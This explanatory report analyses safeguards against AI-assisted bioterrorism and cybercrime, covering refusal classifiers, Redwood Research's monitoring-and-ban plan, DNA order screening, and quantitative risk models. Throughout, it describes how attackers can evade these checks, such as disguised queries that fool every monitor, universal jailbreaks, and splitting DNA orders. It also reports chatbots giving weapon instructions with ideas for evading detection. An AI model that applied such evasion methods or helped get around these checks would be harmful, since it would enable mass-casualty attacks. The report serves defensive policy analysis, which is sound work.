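If ten people a year seriously seek help with a weapon, and each person who gets it has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% a year without a safeguard. A safeguard that permanently stops nine people in ten reduces it to about 1%, and one that stops 99 in 100 reduces it to about 0.1%. Someone who will accept at most a 0.1% annual risk therefore needs the stronger safeguard, even though the weaker one removes about nine tenths of the risk.

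O'Gara made only the more modest claim that defences which stop some attackers can still be valuable, because most people cannot devise new attacks and real attackers have limited resources. He wanted robustness to be one layer of protection among several. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* goes further and considers how a company could manage the risk without solving the robustness problem at all, an approach the next section examines.

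In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works on Anthropic's safety policy, looks for ways to reduce risk a little at a time. He rejects the view that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face near-certain disaster. He counts Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success, but he is unsure that it deserved all the effort it received, and asks whether being highly robust on a few subjects is better than being somewhat robust on many. That question is a difficulty for anyone who demands near-perfect robustness, because staff who spend a year closing the last gaps in one classifier are not available for other work.

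One good argument for the stronger claim remains. The examples so far compare a guarded model with an unguarded one, but a company may release a powerful model only because it trusts the safeguard. The right comparison is then with no release, and a safeguard that stops 90% of attackers leaves more risk than if the model had stayed private. The safeguard therefore has to be good enough to justify the release, given the model's benefits to other users. If competitors would release a similar model anyway, the comparison shifts back towards the unguarded model, and an imperfect safeguard looks better again.

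Nobody knows how strict the standard has to be, because nobody knows how large the risk would be without safeguards. Anthropic turned on its stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

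## The case for combining leaky refusals with other safeguards

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, focus on how soon a company can identify a person who sends dangerous requests, whereas people who defend friction and people who demand near-perfect robustness both ask how many of those requests a safeguard blocks. Under Greenblatt and Shlegeris's proposal, the company may end up answering some dangerous requests, provided it catches the user before the answers are enough to make a weapon. Greenblatt wrote most of the proposal, originally as a reply to O'Gara, and thought it would work with models no harder to jailbreak than Claude 2 and GPT-4, which were current at the time.

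Greenblatt was considering an attack by a small team without top experts, which would get stuck on its own, as Aum Shinrikyo did. To help such a team substantially, a model would have to give it the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. He estimated that this would take at least hundreds of messages to the model, and possibly thousands, each giving the company another chance to notice the misuse.

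### A separate, closely watched biology service

The company first removes biology data, particularly on virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data and checks that the model is weak in biology. Customers who need help with biology use a separate service, which runs a version of the model with that data put back. This service might cost five times as much as the ordinary one, to pay for the extra checks and discourage people from using it for anything else.

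Customers have to prove who they are to open an account, for example with a passport. This makes it hard for a banned customer to open a second account and gives the police a name. The company also trains the biology model to refuse dangerous requests, which Greenblatt considered useful but not essential.

A group of AI monitors then reads what passes through the service, and the company deliberately makes them different from one another. Some use a different underlying model. Some see only the question or only the answer, and others see a paraphrase or a text with random parts missing. A monitor that sees less is worse at its ordinary job but harder for an attacker to fool. The monitors also look for attempted jailbreaks and may consider a customer's earlier queries and stated reason for using the service.

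Company biologists read the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, plus a random sample. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently, refers the case to the FBI and considers suing. It may also temporarily ban the user's close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban.

Greenblatt suggested sending moderately suspicious queries to a weaker model that could not help much with a weapon. Users might notice the switch, however, and learn which wording to avoid. He also suggested pausing accounts with many flagged queries until an auditor has read them. Anthropic and OpenAI now use several of these measures, including log review, vetted access for scientists and account bans, but they also rely heavily on classifiers that block answers outright.

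Cybercrime needs a different version of the plan. Thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, already hack for a living, so a model adds harm mostly by making their labour cheaper. Greenblatt estimated that a company could hold the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal queries under about 100,000, which leaves much more room for error than a biological weapon does. But the company cannot move programming to a separate service, because ordinary customers need it, and passport checks may be impractical for the main product. He would have cheap monitors read everything and people audit perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%, adding identity checks only if the estimated damage passed a threshold. His estimate does not cover an attack that disabled a power grid, which would be closer to the biological case.

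### How a 5% catch rate adds up

In Greenblatt's example of the biology plan, the company can afford to have people read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. A competent attacker needs 100 answers and disguises the queries so well that each has just a 5% chance of reaching an auditor and giving the attacker away.

If the queries are independent, the chance that all 100 escape notice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The company therefore catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time, even though its monitors miss 95% of harmful queries. Unlike a refusal, which fails if the attacker gets past it once, monitoring succeeds if it flags any one of the 100 queries.

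The result depends heavily on the number of queries. The chance of catching the attacker is 5% with one query and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten. Greenblatt acknowledged that between one and 30 very good answers could be dangerous, for instance by supplying a high-level idea or pointing to exactly the right source. He doubted that this would help much with bioterrorism, but said it might be a crux of the disagreement. The plan is therefore much less effective against a trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge than against a novice.

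The 5% detection rate has to include both the monitors flagging a query and the auditors recognising it as harmful. If the monitors flag 5% of harmful queries and the auditors recognise only half of those, the detection rate is 2.5% per query, and the company catches a 100-query attacker about 92% of the time. Even at 5% per query, the first detection comes after 20 queries on average, and an attacker can send 100 in an afternoon. Unless the company pauses flagged accounts or the auditors review flags quickly, the attacker may have every answer before being caught.

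Leaky refusals make monitoring more effective by forcing attackers to send more queries. Suppose refusals block half of an attacker's queries at random, and monitors catch 5% of all queries, whether or not the model answers them. Someone who needs ten answers has to send about 20 queries, which raises the chance of catching them from 40% to about 63%. If refusals block nine in ten queries, which would still be a poor barrier by itself, the attacker has to send about 100, and the chance is over 98%. A universal jailbreak cancels this benefit. The benefit may also be smaller if, as the Frontier Model Forum worries, a refusal prompts attackers to change tactics.

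All of these figures depend on the plan's weakest assumption, that each query gives the company an independent chance to detect misuse. An attacker who finds a disguise that gets past the monitors once will use it again. Greenblatt said the plan would fail if a user could both jailbreak the model and reliably fool the monitors.

Suppose one attacker in ten finds a disguise that no monitor ever detects, and the monitors catch 5.6% of queries from the other attackers. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the results change.

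| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching them if every query has a 5% chance | Chance if one attacker in ten fools every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 39% |
| 30 | 79% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Correlated misses hardly matter when an attacker needs few queries, but when an attacker needs many, they limit the share of attackers who are caught, no matter how many queries each one makes. Among attackers who need 100 queries, correlation raises the share who escape from 0.6% to about 10%. The average catch rate is the same in both columns, so a company that measures only that rate would miss the difference.

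Greenblatt addresses this with varied monitors and a realistic test before launch. In the test, teams that include experts in both biology and language models would try to get answers to about 50 varied dangerous queries without the company noticing. They could practise first on open-weight models, as real attackers might. If monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching each query, they would catch such a team only 92% of the time. To reach 99%, they would need about a 9% chance per query, so the test sets a higher standard than the worked example does.

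### If two hundred people try

Each attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 answers unnoticed. If 200 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, as supporters of near-perfect robustness would expect.

Greenblatt replied that the company would not leave its safeguards unchanged while 200 people tried. He proposed that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build a biological weapon with the company's models, the company must either shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human audits. If the 200 arrive one after another, the rule takes effect once the company has caught four, and the chance that anyone has escaped by then is about 2%. The company also learns from the caught attackers how well its safeguards worked.

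The rule is a good reply if attempts are spread out and the FBI opens cases promptly. It works less well if many people make attempts in the same week, perhaps because somebody has just posted a jailbreak. It also depends on catching people, because attackers who fool every monitor trigger no investigations. A company could therefore be well below its limit of three while the most capable group carried on.

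The plan would also give honest users less privacy, and Greenblatt accepted that people should not expect queries to powerful models to be private. A permanent ban for attempted jailbreaking would also affect some scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biology safeguards, including regional access restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

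The plan also does not help with a model that people can download and run themselves, as Greenblatt pointed out. Controls outside the AI system can still apply to people who use such a model.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, and many biosecurity specialists think the best place to intervene is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio published by the think tank IFP, reports an assessment of more than 200 other points where governments might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, few companies can make long stretches of it, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's purpose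 than the purchase of a pipette does.

To screen an order, the supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. It then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software exists for it. Checking the customer used to be slow and expensive, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

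Nucleic acid screening was voluntary for most of its history. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued its first guidance as a best practice in 2010, later made following revised guidance a condition of research funding, and withdrew that condition in mid-2025. Many large suppliers screened anyway, at their own expense, while competing against firms that did not.

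A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what certification involves. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

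It resembles Greenblatt's plan in that verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an attempt that fails at one supplier can still expose the buyer. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, and see this as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls.

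The policy's largest gap is that companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money may still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to the whole American market, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. The policy also does not bind buyers abroad. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August that Britain had only guidance on screening, but that ministers were considering a law. New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the European Union has put screening into its proposed Biotech Act.

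王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed further problems that specialists raised in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that a would-be bioterrorist could stay below the 50-nucleotide threshold and spread purchases across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use. She added that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work in time.

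The screening software also has weaknesses. In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded screening programs in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have addressed another weakness with an algorithm that examines a whole order instead of one fragment at a time. In their test data it identified every disguised order without a false alarm, Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports. The algorithm cannot detect an order split among several firms unless those firms share information.

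The dispute over whether partial screening is worth having follows the same lines as the one about refusals. ChinaTalk argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can undo everyone else's work, and that a system that works 99.9% of the time can still fail catastrophically. IFP rejects this weakest-link reasoning, arguing that screening also deters people and leaves evidence. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected.

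The comparison holds only while attackers are unsure which suppliers screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of meeting a check that works, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks entirely. For this reason IFP opposes publishing lists of the companies that screen, even though a list would reward them commercially. The American policy may create part of the same problem, since researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. An uncertified supplier might still screen, but an attacker would have a better idea of where to start.

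IFP modelled an imaginary attacker who may give up, try a supplier, get caught or try again. In this model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, protection improves quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen, and screening by 70% to 80% would meaningfully reduce the risk. IFP campaigns for screening, and its estimate can't be tested against a real attack because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Practical tests suggest that the present level of screening is too low. An older NTI estimate gave voluntary screeners about 80% of the world market by sales, but IFP reports several exercises in which testers could obtain hazardous sequences from suppliers that screened badly or not at all. Even if 80% of sales go through screening, many small firms may not screen.

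### When layers fail together

Layering imperfect safeguards is appealing because, if they work independently, the fractions of attackers who get past each one multiply. If refusals and monitoring stop 90 of 100 attackers, and DNA screening would stop 80 of the 100 on its own, then ten get past the first layer and only two of those get past the second, so the two layers together stop 98%.

The multiplication is valid only if attackers who beat one layer are no more or less likely than the rest to beat the other. Suppose the ten who get past the AI company's safeguards are the most skilled and best funded of the 100, and all ten are among the 20 whom DNA screening would miss. Then ten get through instead of two, and screening has added nothing. These figures are invented, but they show how much the combined result can change while each layer's separate test results stay the same.

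Some causes of correlated failure are obvious. A legitimate scientist who turns to terrorism has a passport, a university address and a plausible research purpose, which would help them pass both the AI company's identity check and the DNA supplier's. Making the checks stricter does little to stop this person, because both checks rely on the same evidence.

A failed refusal can also weaken the other safeguards, because someone who has jailbroken a model can ask it for help getting past them. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that chatbots had given scientists instructions for biological weapons, in some cases with ideas for evading detection, according to The Straits Times. Monrad and colleagues, who support screening DNA orders, concede that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They also say that checking only gene-length orders is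 not enough, because new techniques can assemble genomes from short pieces.

Other differences between the layers help defenders. Hobbyists who are good at jailbreaking usually have no laboratory and no record that would satisfy a DNA supplier. The supplier can also check an order without knowing which chatbot the customer used, so a jailbreak that gets past every monitor at an AI company does not directly affect the supplier's software.

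Adding a different kind of safeguard therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss many of the same requests. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) includes several kinds of safeguards among its priorities, including classifiers for AI tools that design biological molecules, rewards for people who report safety flaws, disease surveillance and the checking of audit logs before anyone makes the DNA. Checking the logs would let a supplier see how a customer arrived at a sequence, which would connect the digital and physical safeguards. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would reduce deaths no matter who caused the outbreak or how they got past the earlier checks.

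### What forecasters expected from the combination

No one can measure how much such a combination reduces the risk of a pandemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Taken literally, the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

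The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. Participants then considered 13 ways AI might improve. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

In a different scenario, AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place. Developers would have to keep the most advanced models' parameters private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA companies in the major economies would have to screen both customers and orders. On these medians, the measures together would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

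That supports combining safeguards, but it gives less support to leaky refusals in particular. The 0.4% figure covers jailbreak protection and DNA screening together, so it does not show how much of the reduction the experts credited to each. The institute's summary also does not specify how hard the protected models were supposed to be to jailbreak, so an expert could have answered 0.4% while assuming either near-perfect robustness or protection that delayed a jailbreak by a week.

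The numbers are expert judgements about an event too rare for anyone to check them against a track record. The experts were wrong about a forecast that could be checked. Most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, read literally, imply a risk of 1.5%. But they might instead have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, since a model can do well at written troubleshooting without making a novice competent in the lab.

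Neither set of measures was fully in place by November 2026. Several developers were still releasing capable open-weight models. The new American screening rule applied only to buyers with federal research money and was almost a year from taking full effect.

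## A model of expected harm from jailbreak effort

Forecasting how much safeguards reduce the risk of an epidemic means judging several things at once, including how hard the safeguards are to beat and how many people would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from Redwood Research and AISI, separate these judgements in an example safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The key step in theirs converts the hours testers need to beat the safeguards into expected harm, which is the harm from a successful attack multiplied by its probability. The developer in the example is imaginary, and the figures are illustrative.

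The attacker is a person with little relevant experience, working alone with less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The calculation leaves out trained specialists and organised groups, so the developer has to argue separately that its AI assistant could not add much risk by helping them.

### From testers' hours to a curve

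The developer first asks specialists in the threat to write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of the project in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards never see the set, because they might tune the safeguards to those requests. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can replace them with safer ones, but then has to show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

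A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. It consists of contractors with a record of beating safeguards and members of the public who enter a bounty programme. Clymer and colleagues want to pay both groups for succeeding and bar contractors from owning shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the model passes. Testers may take the requests in any order, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer), and testers can try again after a low score. A real attacker has no grader and can't start with the easiest questions. The test is deliberately easier than a real attack so that any error overstates the risk.

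For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The shape of the curve matters as well as its height, because testers with very different curves can have the same success rate. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours has a line that stays flat for 40 hours and then climbs steeply, while a tester who needs a new trick for each request has a line that climbs slowly throughout.

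Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds the time needed to replace each account to their total. A second red team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester fulfils ten requests in 20 hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking 15 hours to replace, the developer records 65 hours.

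Patching causes a similar problem. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests in an afternoon. A real novice would gain little from more than a few answers a day, because the rest of the work takes time. So during the test, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

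Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The result is *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards to obtain *r* answers. This time varies between attackers, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a distribution.

### From the curve to expected harm

The second half of the method, which they call the uplift model, compares three situations. In one there is no AI assistant, in another the assistant has no safeguards, and in the last it has them. Expected harm per year in each situation is

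*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times.

Only *p* changes between the three situations. Experts estimate *p*ₙₒₙₑ, the curve for people without the assistant, and use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate *p*ₚᵣₑ, the curve for people with the unguarded assistant. (The paper prints *p*ₚᵣₑ in its formula for the world without the assistant, apparently by mistake.) The curve for the guarded assistant, *p*ₚₒₛₜ, comes from the red-team results:

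*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

Here *Q* is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 that they would otherwise have had on day 30. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that people give up between day 30 and day 90.

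The risk the guarded assistant adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm with no assistant, or *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ. The assistant adds no risk if jailbreaking it takes more time than its help would save, because a sensible attacker would then ignore it.

The number of attempts and the damage per success are factors in every term, so they cancel out of the percentage by which safeguards cut the added risk. A developer can therefore estimate that percentage without knowing how many people attempt mass murder each year, but would need that number to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

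Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, admit that some are false and argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but a posted jailbreak might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Another is that an AI assistant changes the risk only through the time an attempt takes, but a novice who never finds a jailbreak is stopped rather than delayed. They also assume that novices ask the guarded assistant the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unguarded one, but a real attacker might save up the few questions that matter most.

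### The threshold and what happens after release

To use the estimate, the developer needs a threshold, *T*, for the expected harm its assistant may add, so it must translate a label such as "high risk" into a number, such as deaths per year. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below *T*, and it keeps testing afterwards because far more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimate starts to approach *T*, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access, a period that Clymer and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary.

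Clymer and colleagues check whether acting within a month is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold *T*, because novices still need weeks or months of work after they get the jailbreak. A developer that acts within a month therefore stays below *T*. The three months depend on the example's invented inputs, and a developer that started closer to its threshold would have less time. The reasoning also fails for attacks that take days. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open problem, and they think this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

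According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a developer could instead show that the model is too weak to add much risk even without safeguards, or that society is prepared well enough to withstand the misuse, for example because it has strengthened critical infrastructure.

### Three groups of attackers

A simpler calculation brings back the skilled attackers that Clymer and colleagues leave out. The added risk is the sum, over groups of attackers, of

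number of attackers × share who get past the safeguard × chance that each then causes a catastrophe with the model's help

The last factor should count only catastrophes the attacker could not have caused without the model. Multiplying and adding like this is accurate enough when every probability is small.

All the figures in the next table are invented. In one year, 1,000 casual actors, 50 determined novices and two skilled groups ask a model for help. The safeguard stops 99% of the casual actors, 80% of the novices and 10% of the skilled groups. When somebody publishes a jailbreak, these shares fall to 50%, 20% and zero. The last three columns give the yearly chance of a catastrophe per 10,000.

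| Group | Number | Chance each, with the model's help | No safeguard | Safeguard | Safeguard after a published jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual actors | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Determined novices | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Skilled groups | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 10.0 | 4.6 | 8.5 |

The safeguard cuts the number of attackers who get through by 98%, from 1,052 to about 22, but it cuts the added risk by only 54%. Most of the benefit comes from stopping 40 determined novices, which removes four times as much risk as stopping 990 casual actors.

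People who hold the three views could all accept this arithmetic and still disagree about its inputs, such as how dangerous the skilled groups are. If each skilled group has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 1 in 5,000, the total risk without a safeguard rises to 46 in 10,000, and the same safeguard cuts it by only about 20%. Supporters of near-perfect robustness think this is closer to reality. But the safeguard now removes 9 chances in 10,000 instead of 5.4, because it still stops a tenth of the skilled groups and each is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

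People also disagree about how long the safeguard keeps working. The published jailbreak lowers the reduction in risk from 54% to 15%. If such a jailbreak works on only one day in ten, as Anthropic hoped to ensure, and attackers try on random days, the average reduction is still about 50%. If they wait for a day when a jailbreak is available, the reduction is 15%. Supporters of friction expect developers to keep those days rare and novices to need help on the other days too.

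The model can include other safeguards by multiplying each row by the share of remaining attackers who also get past them. Suppose monitoring and DNA screening stop half of whoever remains in each group. The reduction in expected harm rises from 54% to 77%, and after a published jailbreak it rises from 15% to nearly 58%. The extra layer removes more risk in the second case because more risk remains after refusals. If it stops no one in the skilled groups, because attackers who beat one safeguard can also beat the next, the 77% drops to 59%.

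They also differ over how much risk is acceptable. Someone who will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year will reject this safeguard despite the 54% cut. Stopping every casual actor and novice would not satisfy that person, because the skilled groups alone would still pose a risk of 3.6 in 10,000.

### A model with real estimates

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, does a similar calculation with actual numbers. He estimates the yearly risk that a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies the number of people with the money and education to try by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as DNA screening, the yearly chance that such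 a person would try, the chance that the virus spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then considers an AI system without safeguards that raises from 1% to 11% the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps with planning. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%.

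Multiplying his central estimates for each group shows which groups the risk comes from. The totals differ slightly from his because he ran simulations over the whole range of each input.

| Group | People with the means | Could make a virus, without and with AI | Yearly epidemic risk without AI | Yearly epidemic risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
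| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | | | 0.16% | 1.13% |

Without AI, nearly three quarters of the risk comes from the biologists. Almost nine tenths of the risk that AI adds comes from the other two groups, who are much less likely to try but far more numerous. This is the situation that supporters of friction describe. If the safeguard in the invented example stopped 99% of the last group, 80% of the graduates and 10% of the biologists, it would remove about 75% of the added risk. After a published jailbreak, it would still remove about 24%.

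Righetti's result depends heavily on his exclusion of larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, and he suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk. He chose lone wolves partly because better-resourced attackers may already be able to succeed without AI, in which case AI would add less risk through them. This reasoning applies to a virus that people already know how to make, and it is weaker if AI could help a capable group design something worse.

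Righetti also estimates how long would-be attackers persist, which is the *f*(*t*) that Clymer and colleagues need. He draws on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and uses diets and gym memberships as a rough check. He concludes that each time the required effort doubles, about half of the people still trying drop out. Of those who would spend at least one month on an attack, about 32% would spend at least three months and 8% at least a year.

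Combining the two models suggests that a safeguard has to roughly double the length of a project to halve the number of people who finish it. In the earlier example, safeguards stretched a 30-day project to 90 days, so about a third of attackers would remain and the risk would fall by about two thirds. A universal jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find, the average among the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge, adds about a third of a working month. On Righetti's pattern, this would deter about a quarter of people whose project otherwise takes one month, but only about 5% of those whose project takes six. Many novices would need far more than 50 hours to find a jailbreak, or would never find one, while people who copy one would need far less.

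Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts constant, whereas Righetti assumes that AI help doubles the rate at which graduates try, because people are more willing to attempt what they expect to achieve. The difference matters because the effects of more attempts and higher success multiply. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one in a million a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. If he is right, safeguards that make success look unlikely would deter some attempts, a benefit that Clymer and colleagues' model leaves out.

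### Inputs nobody can measure

Righetti calls the number of people who would try to start an epidemic the hardest of his inputs to estimate. A developer can measure how long skilled testers take to beat its safeguards, and laboratory trials can show how many novices succeed with AI help, but no test can measure how many people would make an attempt. Past cases involving chemical, biological and nuclear materials suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, and attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1. Forecasters' answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100.

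Public records do not settle the matter, because police do not report every plot they stop. Records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Motives also change in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average from a quiet decade can mislead.

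Two other inputs are almost as uncertain. Forecasters split into two camps over whether any known virus design could start an epidemic, a question nobody can safely test. Estimates of the average death toll depend on a few enormous epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but the range falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

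Measuring what AI adds is also harder in biology than in many other fields. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain data, differences between places and environments, and the role of hands-on skill in laboratory work. These make it difficult to establish a credible no-AI baseline. Many of the same experts were still confident that meaningful risk reduction is possible now.

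Six specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, close to his own. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read his reasoning and figures first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, their ranges widened at each step, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. Righetti notes that earlier researchers reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models, and that a good record of predicting the past is little guide to events this rare.

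*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are popular for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons partly because developers lack reliable estimates of the risk itself. A developer can measure whether its model helps novices, but it must then set a threshold for acceptable help without much evidence.

Cybercrime is common enough to leave more data, but a model of it still needs estimates of how many people will attack and how often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes the same work, each model multiplies the frequency of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The models split frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes, to separate the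 effect of AI bringing in new attackers from that of AI letting existing attackers attack more often.

Estimates can also go out of date quickly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite attack code. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so their baseline estimate may have been too low by the time people read the results.

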